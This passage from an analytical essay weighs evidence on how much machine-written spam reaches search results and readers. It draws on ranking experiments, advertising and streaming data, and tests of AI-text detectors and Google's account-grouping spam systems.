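Google's spam updates improve the systems that detect violations of its spam policies. The consultant Glenn Gabe compares them to patches for spam that the main ranking system has let through. Google released one in August 2025 and four more in 2026.

| Update | Time to complete |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Almost 27 days |
| March 2026 | 19.5 hours |
| June 2026 | About 2 days |
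| August 2026 | 2 days 16 hours |
| September 2026 | 13 days 16 hours |

The durations, which come from Google's status page and Rijo (2026), *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*, are weak evidence of the updates' effects. Google described the March 2026 release as "a normal spam update". In August 2026 it declined to say what percentage of queries the update affected, according to *Google Search Update*, a blog post by the SEO firm On-Page.ai. Google disclosed more about Panda in 2011, when it gave figures for the first release and some of the later ones.

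Observers outside Google thought the August 2026 update was aimed at mass-produced AI text. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, collected such accounts. Gabe (2026), in *The August 2026 Google Spam Update*, described sites that had lost most of their rankings, including one that combined AI-written text with templated pages. Gabe sells help to sites that want to recover, so he mostly hears from sites that have lost rankings. His cases show that the update caught some machine-written spam, but we can't use them to calculate what share got through, because we don't know how much the update missed.

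Originality.ai's figures help little here. A later Hindi edition of the same study puts the share of machine-written pages at a record 19.56% in July 2025, 18.74% on 18 August and 17.31% on 17 September. The August 2025 update was under way by September, but the decline began before the update did. The share had also fallen by about two and a half points between January and May 2025, then risen again.

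Google's results have been harder to check from outside since September 2026. According to Ahrefs' *An update on Google's poisoning of search results* (2026), between 5% and 20% of the results that its data providers collect are now false. *Semrush confirms 'poisoned' Google results are impacting SEO tools* (Goodwin, 2026) reports the same problem at Ahrefs' main competitor. Trade reports cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026) describe social media sites and forums appearing in place of the pages that really rank. Law's data from June 2026 predate the problem, but anyone comparing results from before and after the September 2026 update could easily mistake the false results for a change in ranking.

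### Do ranking programs prefer machine-written text?

A search engine could favour machine-written text without anyone intending it. Older ranking programs, such as BM25, look for the query's words on the page. Neural rankers compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the query and the page. In 2024, Dai, Zhou and colleagues reported that neural rankers tend to place machine-written text above human-written text, a preference researchers call source bias. Other work that He and Govindan cite did not find this preference in rankers that match words.

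Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested what happens as machine-written pages accumulate. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and collected ten pages for each from Google. They had GPT-5-nano, a cheap language model, act as an SEO specialist and write 20 more pages per question. For each new page, the model combined a random selection of the ten originals and included their most distinctive keywords. The researchers added these pages to the originals one at a time, ranked the pool after each addition, and had a model answer the question from the top ten pages.

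With 20 added pages, machine-written text made up 67% of the pool but 81% of BM25's top ten. The third and fourth columns below give the results as pass rates.

| Added pages per question | Machine-written share of top ten | Added pages that reach the top ten | Original pages that do | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 100% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 43% | 86% | 57% | 69.5% |
| 10 | 68% | 68% | 32% | 69.1% |
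| 20 | 81% | 40% | 19% | 67.7% |

As the number of added pages rose from five to 20, their pass rate fell by more than half, but their share of the top ten nearly doubled. Machine-written pages displaced other pages, a possibility that the sceptics' argument from limited space leaves out.

A language model that ranked the pages gave similar results, with 80% of the top ten machine-written at the end. The accuracy of its answers rose slightly, from 68.4% to 70.2%. Accuracy held up because 67% of the added pages contained the right answer, compared with 52% of the originals. Many of the added pages might still be spam under Google's policy, since they combine other people's work to win a ranking. A reader with a single question would hardly notice the difference. But the results become less varied, because 20 pages that all draw on the same ten add no new evidence and would repeat any mistake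 the ten had in common.

The researchers then tested bad pages, for which GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait without seeing the originals and replaced some of the facts with plausible errors. These pages made up 67% of the pool but only 19% of BM25's top ten and about 0.1% of the language model's. Both rankers favoured the first set of pages and ranked this one low, although the same model wrote both, so a general preference for machine writing can't explain the results. BM25 probably favoured the first set because those pages contained the right keywords. The language model must have responded to more than errors, since 38% of the bad pages still had the correct answer. It may have ranked them low because of their clickbait style.

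The experiment covers only one part of a search engine. Neither ranker used links, the age of a site or visitors' behaviour, the signals that the sceptics trust. Google's *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* says that the company's language systems can't identify unhelpful pages from content alone. The results show what would happen if a search engine could use only text, which is closest to the truth for rare queries.

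### What this implies for the pass rate

One can estimate how likely a machine-written page is to rank compared with any other page. If $x$ is the machine-written share of the results and $m$ the share of the pages that could have appeared there, the ratio of the two pass rates is

$$R=\frac{x/(1-x)}{m/(1-m)}$$

An $R$ of 1 means that machine-written pages do as well as others. In the experiment with good pages and BM25, $R$ ended at about 2.1. For Bing, $x$ is 13.6%, so $R$ is 2.0 if $m$, the share on the web, is 7.3% and 0.5 if it is 25.0%. For Google, Law's data give values of $R$ from 0.4 to 2.2, depending on whether a page must be half or 80% machine-written to count, and on whether $m$ is the Pew study's 10% or Visokay and colleagues' 23.6%.

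These ranges are wide, but they are well above what a filter against machine writing would produce. For comparison, the text filter that Ntoulas and colleagues built in 2006 let through 14% of spam and 98.7% of non-spam pages, a ratio of 0.14. Neither Google nor Bing seems to filter machine-written pages nearly as strictly, which fits Google's stated policy of judging pages by their usefulness.

A search engine with a very good spam filter could still have a ratio near 0.5. Suppose a quarter of all sites are machine-written, half of those are spam, and the search engine blocks all the spam and nothing else. Machine-written sites would then make up 14.3% of the results, slightly more than He and Govindan found. Bing's filter is not that good, because about 555 of the 2,470 machine-written sites in its results were on revived old addresses. Many of these were probably spam, but the researchers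 did not judge them individually.

Daniliants' *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search* summarises an experiment that comes closer to measuring a pass rate. The experimenters published 2,000 unedited machine-written articles on 20 new domains with no links. Google indexed 71% of them within 36 days, and they received 122,000 impressions in the first month. By the third month only 3% were still among the top 100 results for any query, so at most 3% were in the top ten. Even the first month's total was small, at 61 impressions per article. If one impression in 50 led to a click, the average article had 1.2 visits that month, and it needs four to pay for two cents' worth of writing.

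This result supports the sceptics' view, although the experiment had no human-written articles for comparison. New domains without links do badly in search results whether a person or a model writes their articles, and spammers who buy old domains avoid part of that handicap.

The trend on Google also favours them somewhat. Originality.ai's figure for popular queries fell from 19.1% in January 2025 to 17.3% in September, while the machine-written share of all pages grew from roughly 11% to 16%, by Visokay and colleagues' estimates. Together, these imply that $R$ fell by about two-fifths. Part of the fall may reflect a delay, since new pages take time to earn a rank, and part may come from the detector missing text by newer models. Strong evidence against a change in kind would also require a couple of years of flat results, and these figures cover only eight months.

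There is no sign so far that machine-written pages have overrun Google's results for popular queries. There is much less evidence about rare queries, where cheap writing has made the most new topics profitable. Graphite and Originality.ai both chose popular keywords, and Robertson and colleagues measured the reliability of domains rather than spam. Repeating Bevendorff and colleagues' hand classification with rare queries as well as product searches would be a much better test than another count of machine-written pages.

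## How many people read it?

Machine-written pages have not overrun Google's results for popular queries, but search is only one way to reach readers, and a list of results doesn't show which pages people open. The harm depends on spam's share of people's attention, which can be very different from its share of pages.

Suppose a small web has 1,000 pages, half of them spam, and people make 10,000 visits a month, 100 of them to spam. Spam then makes up half of the pages but gets only 1% of the visits. Now suppose spammers publish another 4,500 pages. If nobody visits the new ones, spam grows to 91% of the pages and still gets 1% of the visits. If the new pages attract visitors at the same rate as the old spam, and other pages keep the visits they had, spam gets about 9%. A count of pages would be the same in both cases.

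The best way to measure attention would be a browsing panel, a group of people who let researchers record the pages they visit. Nobody appears to have published such a study of machine-written pages. The Pew Research Center examined about 2.5 million page visits by 900 American adults in March 2025, but it looked for pages about AI rather than pages written by AI. He and Govindan spent about $300 on computing to classify 100,000 sites from 15 pages each. At that rate, running a detector on the 1.1 million addresses in the Pew data would cost about $220, though many of the pages would be too short to judge or hidden behind a login.

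### What advertising data show

Most of the evidence on audiences comes from the advertising trade. When someone opens a page with ads, the page typically sends an automated market one request for each ad space. DoubleVerify, a firm that advertisers pay to check where their ads appear, tracks requests from pages of low-quality AI-generated content, which the trade calls "AI slop". *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that DoubleVerify's monthly count of these requests rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September.

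For comparison, Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) puts all web visits in 2025 at 8.0 trillion across 56 markets, or about 667 billion a month. If each of the 834 million requests came from a separate visit, slop would account for roughly one visit in 800. The requests probably came from fewer visits, because one page can send several. But DoubleVerify doesn't see every advertisement on the web, and counting the requests it misses would raise the figure.

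An advertising firm also can't see pages that carry no advertisements, such as the 32 sites that existed only to pass links to paying customers. It can't tell whether a visitor read the page or believed it. More ad spaces per page, or a better method of spotting slop, would raise the number of requests even if there were no new readers. DoubleVerify sells protection against bad sites, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

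TAG (2026), an industry body that fights advertising fraud, offers a better comparison because it measured slop and everything else in the same data. In an analysis for the first quarter of 2026, it found that slop received between 1.3% and 2.4% of what a group of advertisers spent through automated markets on the open web. TAG defined slop as mass-produced content that people make mainly with AI to earn money, with little human input or value to the audience. It excluded useful machine-written text, such as summaries of sports results. So, unlike the counts of machine-written pages, this is an estimate of something close to web spam.

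The lower estimate comes from software that examined individual pages, with people checking what it flagged, and the higher one from classifying whole domains. The lower one looks more plausible. TAG found that 88% of slop also counted as "made for advertising", a label for sites that exist mainly to show ads, and it puts all such sites' share of spending at 1.1%. If the 88% refers to spending, the higher estimate implies that 2.1% of the money went to pages that were both, almost twice what the whole category received. The lower estimate implies 1.1%, which is consistent with the category's total and would mean that nearly all made-for-advertising pages are now slop.

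Even the lower figure may not describe readers in general. Advertisers who join a transparency programme probably avoid bad sites better than most, which would make slop look rarer than it is. The share of spending also ranged from 0.11% for one advertiser to 13.84% for another.

The visitors seem to be real. TAG classed 0.05% of the traffic on slop pages as invalid, a category that includes bots, compared with 0.32% on clean pages. Advertisers' usual quality checks therefore don't help much against slop. By TAG's quality-adjusted measure, advertisers paid more for ads on slop pages ($7.08 per thousand) than on clean pages ($6.15).

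### Uploads and plays on a music service

Music streaming services can count both uploads and plays. The French service Deezer runs its own detector on new music and publishes the results. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. But these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of plays.

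Uploaders can have bots play their tracks to collect royalties. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If AI tracks get 2% of plays and 85% of those are fake, only about one genuine play in 300 is of an AI track.

This is weaker support for the sceptics than it looks, because comparing new uploads with all plays is a little unfair. Listeners choose from decades of older music, so most new tracks by human musicians would also get few plays. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which may largely explain their small audience. Listeners are unlikely to have filtered them out by ear, since 97% of people in a survey for Deezer could not tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test.

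Some AI music reaches many people. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026), Wendel reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained none.

The 57% figure is less dramatic than it sounds because it includes anyone with even one AI track in their collection. If a typical collection has 500 tracks (an assumption, since Deezer gives no figure) and AI tracks are scattered through collections at random, an AI share of about one track in 600 would be enough to reach 57%. Most people can therefore have come across AI music even if it is a tiny part of what they play. Spam pages can probably also reach most people while making up a tiny part of what they read.

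Much of the supply has no audience. In July 2026 Deezer began deleting AI tracks that nobody had played for at least six months, along with those that uploaders had used for fraud, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

### Word of mouth as a filter

People often go straight to a site they know or open a link somebody sent them. EMARKETER's *Organic search and social hold their ground in driving web traffic* gives Sensor Tower's breakdown of web visits in the first quarter of 2026.

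| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Directly | 63.8% |
| Unpaid search results | 17.1% |
| Social networks | 15.9% |
| Generative AI | 0.7% |

Almost two-thirds of web traffic is direct visits, and a spam site that nobody has heard of can expect few of those. But a direct visit may be to a social network, where a recommendation algorithm selects what the visitor sees, so the visitor may still come across spam there.

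He and Govindan found that machine-written sites seldom try to win regular readers. Only 2.3% use audience-building tools such as newsletter services, compared with 7.1% of other sites. TAG's data are consistent with this finding. Established publishers carried almost no slop, while about one in 27 ads on unknown domains appeared next to it. Someone who reads only familiar sites would therefore seldom see slop.

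News publishers increasingly depend on this sort of loyalty. Direct visits are making up for part of their losses from search, and a growing share of their traffic comes from email, apps and messages, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Mainly the larger publishers have managed this. A filter based on reputation also keeps out honest newcomers, who have no regular readers yet.

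Spammers can exploit trusted communities too. DoubleVerify's *YouGov study finds fewer than half of UK consumers say they can identify AI-generated content online* describes a network of more than 40 sites that used AI to mass-produce football articles, including invented quotes from real athletes. Its operators spread the articles through large online fan communities, and DoubleVerify estimates that they reached hundreds of thousands of British fans. Word of mouth works best when the person recommending something has a reputation to lose, but in a fan group with thousands of members, a link may come from a stranger.

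### Feeds that recommend strangers

Some feeds hardly use a site's reputation among readers. Google Discover, for example, shows people articles on their phones without a search. Such feeds typically show an item to some users first, then to more if enough of them respond, so an alarming headline can do well even if nobody has heard of the site. Discover is now a major source of readers for news sites. Between 2023 and 2025, web search fell from 51% to 27% of the traffic Google sent to more than 400 publishers, while Discover rose to 68%, according to NewzDash figures in PPC Land's *Google Discover feeds users AI and YouTube while publishers watch traffic vanish*.

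The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had found more than 4,000 fake AI news websites by July 2025 (Waugh, 2025, *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*). Most were in French, and most of their creators were SEO experts. That October, Waugh reported that fake stories from publishers with no history had received tens of millions of views in a week (Waugh, 2025, *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform*). One false headline about new driving licence rules for people over 62 had more than 40 million views in Britain, according to Eidosmedia's *Why is Google Discover promoting fake news*, which draws on press reports.

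These "views" probably count how often a headline appeared on someone's phone. If one in 50 led to a click, 40 million views would bring 800,000 visits. That is still a huge audience for one article, and a false headline can also mislead people who never open it. By contrast, the 2,000 machine-written articles in the Google search experiment averaged 61 impressions each in their first month.

The consultant Malcolm Coles thinks the spammers were probably buying lapsed web addresses to inherit their reputation. He suggests in Press Gazette's *Google promises Discover fix as more fake AI stories top rankings* that Google could go back to showing only trusted publishers. Inherited reputation and alarming headlines are older than language models, and a person could easily have written the article about driving licences. Automatically generated text let spammers run thousands of sites and try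 many stories until one drew a large audience.

Google also responded in a familiar way. Search Engine Land's *Google Discover fixing fake AI spam problem* reports that Google said it was working on a fix. In February 2026, Google changed Discover to show less clickbait and more original work from sites with expertise in a subject (Google, 2026). *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google later began replacing some publishers' links with its own AI-written summaries, which leaves fewer places for both spammers and honest publishers.

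A single video on a short-video feed can draw an even larger audience. The giraffe video that 404 Media cited had 362 million views, equal to more than two-fifths of the ad requests that DoubleVerify counted from all slop pages in September 2026. One company told TAG that 25% to 40% of the advertising space on social video was "misaligned", and that slop was a large and growing part of this. That estimate comes from a single vendor, and "misaligned" is a vague term.

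A spammer who can't get into a feed can buy visitors. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that advertise AI companions and send people who click to machine-written pages full of other ads. The networks drew over 2 million visits a month in early 2026. This method doesn't depend on search ranking or word of mouth, but it is profitable only if visitors earn the spammer more than the advertisements cost.

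### Has the audience grown as fast as the supply?

DoubleVerify counted more than five times as many slop sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and Flynn and Fischer report that traffic to them quadrupled. Average traffic per site therefore fell by at least a fifth. The sceptics would expect readership to grow more slowly than supply, as it did, but they would also expect total readership to grow much less than this because people's attention is limited.

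The number of sites is a crude measure of supply, because one operator can add hundreds at once. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes one group that ran more than 200. Better detection could also explain part of both increases. Axios reports that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near half for more than a year, so more people writing with AI does not fully explain the growth in slop.

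The most recent figures may even suggest the opposite. If the number of slop sites kept growing fivefold a year, it would have roughly tripled between January and September 2026, while ad requests grew 4.5 times. In that case, either the average site gained readers or its owners put more ads on each page.

The share of advertisers' spending that went to made-for-advertising sites also rose. It was between 0.4% and 0.6% throughout 2025 and 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to ANA, the American advertisers' association that worked with TAG. The number of participating companies rose from 54 to 86 over the same period, so some of the increase may come from newcomers who were less careful about where their ads appeared.

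Deezer's figures are too imprecise to settle the matter. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025) reported more than 50,000 AI uploads a day in November 2025, with AI tracks receiving about 0.5% of plays. By January 2026 their share of plays was 1% to 3%. Deezer still gave that range in October, although daily uploads had risen by half since January. The AI share of plays could have doubled over that period and stayed within the range.

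Low readership favours the sceptics. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, these advertisers spent only one or two dollars in every hundred of their open-web spending on slop. The growth in traffic is harder for the sceptics to explain, though a larger audience for the same sort of page is still a difference in amount. If slop's share of spending quadrupled, as its traffic did, it would reach 5% to 10%, and limited attention would become a weak argument for the sceptics' view.

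## Can filters still recognise spam?

Filters have to keep finding spam if its audience is to stay small while the supply grows. A spammer can use a language model to get past most checks on a page's wording and most checks for copied text, but the model can't supply links from established pages or a long record of normal behaviour.

### Repetition and copying

The old checks still catch crude spam. In *Scoring Without the Engine*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) used programs to turn 500 English pages into several kinds of spam. They then tried two simple checks, one measuring how often words recur on a page and the other using shingles to find near-duplicates. For comparison, they lengthened the clean pages by the same amount with harmless filler.

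The figures below give the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen spam page as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect check scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Kind of spam | Repetition check | Near-duplicate check |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy keyword stuffing | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Keywords scattered through the text | 0.883 | 0.315 |
| Many added links | 0.859 | 0.629 |
| Duplicated text | 0.670 | 0.685 |
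| Padding with stock phrases | 0.521 | 0.415 |

Both checks detect stuffing almost perfectly but are useless against padding. None of these attacks used a language model, so the results probably overstate how well the checks would work on text that a model writes from scratch, which gives them little to measure. Careless spammers still leave signs that they used a model. For example, He and Govindan found a site whose car-maintenance guides all began with a stray piece of formatting code, almost certainly left over from a model's output.

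Bajemon and Rochet, who work for a company in the field, also designed a quality score that is hard to inflate. It combines 11 measures of the text and takes the square root of each, so an increase from 0 to 25 on a measure counts as much as one from 25 to 100. The most effective single trick added 6.1 points out of 100. This limits what a spammer gains by adding quotations or statistics, but a fluent spam page could score well without any tricks. The score was worse than the repetition check at detecting every kind of spam in the table.

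### How Binoculars works

Another approach is to look for signs that a language model wrote the text. Models tend to choose words that other models also rate as probable, so a simple test could flag text made up of such words. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) explain why this test fails. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A model that hasn't seen the request rates this combination as very improbable, so the test classifies the text as human-written.

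Binoculars corrects for this by comparing the surprise with what one would expect at that point in the text. Its score is

$$B=\frac{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P_i(x_i)}{-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v}Q_i(v)\log P_i(v)}$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the text's $L$ tokens, $P_i(v)$ is the probability that one model gives to each possible token $v$ at that position, and $Q_i(v)$ is the probability that a closely related model gives to it. The top line is the first model's average surprise at the actual words. The bottom line is the surprise it would feel on average if the second model had picked each word.

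The capybara passage scores a high 2.20 on the top line, but about 3.0 on the bottom line, because the models predicted surprising words in such a strange text. The ratio is 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901 under which Binoculars classifies a text as machine-written. Human writing usually scores higher because it differs more from what the models predict.

In 2024 this method caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. It had not been trained on ChatGPT's writing, which suggested that it would also work on later models. But it depends on a difference between model and human writing, so a model that imitated human writing perfectly would be undetectable.

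### Newer models pass the free detectors

He and Govindan's site classifier relies on Binoculars. In 2025 it caught nearly all the sites they had made with Wix's AI website builder. Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, and the classifier caught none of the 67 new sites the researchers then made with it. The median page on the new sites had a Binoculars score of 0.97, compared with 0.86 on the old ones.

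The researchers didn't know what Wix had changed, so they also had nine models released in 2026 each write the text for seven sites. The classifier labelled all the sites by Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol) as human. In its worse trials, it missed six of the seven by Claude Sonnet 5.5 but at most two of the seven by MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 or DeepSeek V3.2. Seven sites per model is a small sample, but the pattern is clear. Pooling 15 pages per site didn't help, because nearly all the pages had shifted towards human-like scores. The best free alternative the researchers tried, L2D, which has a language model rewrite each text as part of the test, still missed up to 43% of the new Wix sites.

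The commercial detector Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 texts in a test set of 660 blog posts from the Wix sites and 660 pages from 2014. Binoculars would have misclassified at least 37.5% of them at any threshold, compared with 50% for guessing. Pangram missed none of the 660 Wix posts, so its true miss rate on similar text is probably below 0.5%. In a smaller check for *Synthetic Sources?*, Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, correctly classified all 200 human texts and all the texts that the researchers had generated with recent models.

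Detectors are less accurate on harder tests. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 and the free Open Pangram on RAID, a benchmark of texts by many models, mostly from around 2023. Their figures imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% of the machine-written texts.

### Is the obstacle ability or price?

He and Govindan kept using Binoculars because it was cheaper. Classifying 100,000 sites cost them about $300 with Binoculars and would have cost more than $100,000 with Pangram. Their Pangram test cost about $100, or 7.6 cents a page, which is nearly four times the cost of writing a page.

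Checking fewer pages per site could reduce the cost. The researchers needed 15 pages per site because Binoculars makes many mistakes on single pages. If Pangram is as accurate as their test suggests, one page per site would often be enough, and checking 100,000 sites would cost about $7,600. Checking one page would work less well on sites that mix human and machine writing.

Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram processed 30 texts a second, about three times as many as Binoculars. Bestvater and colleagues compared it with a commercial version of Pangram on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96%, but they would agree on about 90% by chance because both classify most pages as human-written. Open Pangram's false positives also cluster on particular sites, which suggests that repeated page elements trigger them rather than the prose. Substack, a newsletter platform, adopted Open Pangram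 to catch machine-written newsletters, according to The Next Web (2026).

Free detectors can also learn from commercial ones. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes ProseLens, a publicly released detector trained on web documents that Pangram had labelled.

| Detector | Machine-written texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProseLens | 98.9% | 0.7% |
| Pangram 4 | 97.3% | 0.3% |
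| Open Pangram | 81.8% | 0.2% |

These are averages over 19 tests on texts written entirely by humans or entirely by machines. They suggest that the ability to detect unedited machine text is widespread, though ProseLens runs on a much larger model than Open Pangram and so needs more computing power.

Price matters much less to a large search engine. Visokay and colleagues found that an average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.59 billion pages with enough text to judge. Checking all of them at He and Govindan's rates would cost about $320,000 with Binoculars and $120 million with Pangram. A company like Google could build its own detector and pay only for the computing. Price is therefore a better explanation for the use of weak detectors by researchers and small websites than for any failure at Google.

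Detectors are still unreliable on edited or disguised text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on research abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. When the researchers ran machine-written text through software that disguises it, detection fell to nearly zero. A shopkeeper who asks a model to tidy up a product description may therefore be more likely to trigger a detector than a spammer who disguises machine-written text.

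Penalties also change how people write. In *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) modelled writers who choose how much work to give a language model and how much effort to spend removing the signs of it. In the model, a sign of machine writing becomes more common when people start using language models, then declines once a detector penalises it. They found this pattern in individual words in scientific abstracts. But the decline doesn't mean that people use the models less. Writers who already remove the signs may find it worthwhile to delegate more of the work, and a penalty can also lead people to produce worse text. If search engines penalised a machine-like style, spammers would have a reason to change the style while publishing the same content.

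### Structure and ideas

A detector that ignored wording might be harder to fool. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) tested whether company blog posts written by language models have a recognisable structure. The study used 2,250 posts that 268 companies published before ChatGPT's release. For each one, a model wrote a brief describing what the post should cover, and five models each wrote a new post from the brief. Another model answered 176 questions about the structure of every post, such as whether it stated its thesis before the first section. A classifier learned to identify the machine-written posts from these answers.

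The classifier scored 97.0 out of 100 on companies it hadn't seen in training, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to human and machine-written posts. The machine-written posts typically announced their thesis and structure at the start, presented the subject as the modern answer to an outdated way of working, and ended with a summary. The five models also differed enough from each other that a second classifier, choosing between them and people, named the right source for 68.6% of posts, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

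Word-based detectors scored perfectly on the same posts, so structure is useful mainly if it survives rewording. Madler had each model reword its own posts, which changed 73% of the 13-word sequences. The structural score fell only to 96.1. The rewording was fairly mild, though, since a style-based classifier also lost just one point.

The overall score doesn't show how much worse the classifier did on human-written posts. It wrongly flagged 20 of 290 (6.9%), but missed only nine of 1,450 machine-written posts in their original wording. If a quarter of posts were machine-written, about one in six flagged posts would be human-written.

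A larger problem for spam filtering is that the human-written posts were also marketing, from companies that could plausibly win customers through search. SlopShape separates human-written marketing from machine-written marketing, and neither group is all spam or all useful. Madler also runs Sitefire, which sells a product for generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means shaping content so that AI answer systems use it.

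Rajendhran and colleagues tried to detect where a text's ideas came from. Their detector, IdeaLens, uses a language model to reduce a document to an outline, then classifies only the outline. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the texts that models wrote from only a topic. When models wrote from a full human outline, it flagged 6.8%, while the detector Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4%. If a plumber dictated useful advice for a model to write up, Pangram would probably flag the text and IdeaLens probably wouldn't.

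IdeaLens tends to flag claims that could apply to anything, or that give numbers without enough context to check them. It tends to treat a text as human if the text names sources that a reader could look up or discusses drawbacks. This comes closer to measuring usefulness, but IdeaLens would probably miss a modern version of article spinning, in which a spammer has a model reword somebody else's article. The ideas in such an article are human, and IdeaLens flagged only 5.6% of human documents that a model had polished, paraphrased or rewritten.

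### Google groups accounts before judging their content

Google has described a video platform's detection system that doesn't start with individual videos. The description, in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, doesn't name the platform, but Madler identifies it as YouTube.

The system first looks for groups of channels that the same person or program probably controls, using the timing of their activity and technical signals that only the platform can see. A second program then checks whether the channels in a group publish similar machine-made material. It condenses the frames, sound and transcripts of a channel's videos into a short text, with signals such as how soon after its creation the channel began uploading and how fast it uploads. A language model scores the channel from this summary. The system acts automatically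 when the score is very high, approves channels that are clearly fine, and sends the rest to human reviewers.

Google reports precision and recall for the language model's part of the work. Precision is the share of its decisions that were right, and recall is the share of the relevant channels that it found.

| Material | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Violation | 95% | 83% |
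| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual material | Violation | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual material | Approval | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore | Approval | 72% | 95% |

When the model flagged a violation, it was wrong one time in 20, and it missed up to a third of all violations. More than a quarter of its approvals of shock and gore were mistaken. Mathur and colleagues also report that less than 1% of the system's decisions were later overturned. Requiring channels to belong to a suspicious group may prevent some mistakes, but the low rate of reversals could also mean that few owners appealed.

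The researchers moved from judging single items to judging groups for several reasons. Generative AI can produce endless versions of functionally the same video, each different enough to defeat tools that look for copies. Spammers also keep each item just within the rules, so the abuse is visible only across many items. Judging a group takes less computing per decision than scanning every video, and it reduces the risk of punishing a single creator who is experimenting with AI.

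Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) report in an abstract of the same work that the system is in use and removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months. That averages only 2.6 channels per group, so the system evidently catches many small operators as well as large networks. The full paper describes its results as test data, and neither version estimates how much spam the system missed, so we can't calculate a pass rate.

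A newer Google system uses language models for the investigation itself. *The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes separate AI agents that examine how channels are linked, how they behave and what they post, and another agent that weighs the findings. An agent might report, for example, that every channel in a group uploads within the same five seconds. The researchers built the system partly because signals of coordination often fail to reveal groups, and because spammers vary their videos enough to avoid looking like duplicates. They say that early use shortened investigations, but they give no figures.

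### What carries over to web pages

A search engine has less information about a website than a video platform has about its channels, because site owners don't need a Google account and upload their pages to servers that Google doesn't control. But owners who run many sites often reuse payment accounts, code and designs, which a search engine can look for.

Working as outsiders, He and Govindan found an AdSense ID or affiliate tag on 2,093 of the nearly 24,000 sites they compared. These IDs and tags connected 171 machine-written sites, or 1.7% of those compared, to at least one other site. Using the same combination of software connected 10.9%, but this is weaker evidence of common ownership because many unrelated owners choose the same tools. About half of the sites connected this way used the same combination as sites that weren't mostly machine-written. Google has more information because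 it runs AdSense and knows whom it pays, but that doesn't help with sites that make money in other ways.

Links can expose a group of sites that has no advertising, such as the 32 sites with shared code that all linked to customers of the SAPE network. A single article from these sites would probably look harmless by itself.

Publishing speed is another signal that still works. He and Govindan compared how many new pages the Internet Archive found on established sites before and after ChatGPT's release. The median site that had become mostly machine-written more than doubled its output, while output at the median comparison site fell by about 30%. A news site might also speed up for good reasons, so a search engine would have to combine this signal with other evidence.

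These methods work best against owners with many sites or pages. A spammer who runs one new site, publishes slowly and sells links privately gives a search engine little to connect, but also gives up much of the advantage of cheap text, since the profits at two cents a page come from volume.

### Has a defence been lost?

Filters can no longer rely on spam being badly written, as Ntoulas and colleagues' text statistics did in 2006. Detectors of machine writing don't replace those statistics, because they can't separate a useful machine-written page from a worthless one. None of the tests described here tried to make that distinction on pages that people had labelled as spam or useful, so there is no direct modern counterpart to the 2006 result.

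Defenders began to rely less on a page's text long before ChatGPT. Google's Panda update judged whole sites in 2011, and the video system similarly judges groups of accounts. Defenders can also use language models to read for meaning, which was too expensive in 2006. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Sol, a model can read a thousand-word page and its instructions for about 0.4 cents, a fifth of the two cents it costs to write the page. The defender has to read honest pages too, so if one page in ten is spam, finding each spam page costs about four cents. A search engine can afford that, at least for pages about to appear in its results.

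Language models recognise spam well when it is poorly made. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a language model kept nearly all the clickbait out of the top ten but favoured competent pages that combined other people's work. A model that reads a single page cannot easily tell that the page adds nothing to the ten pages it was based on.

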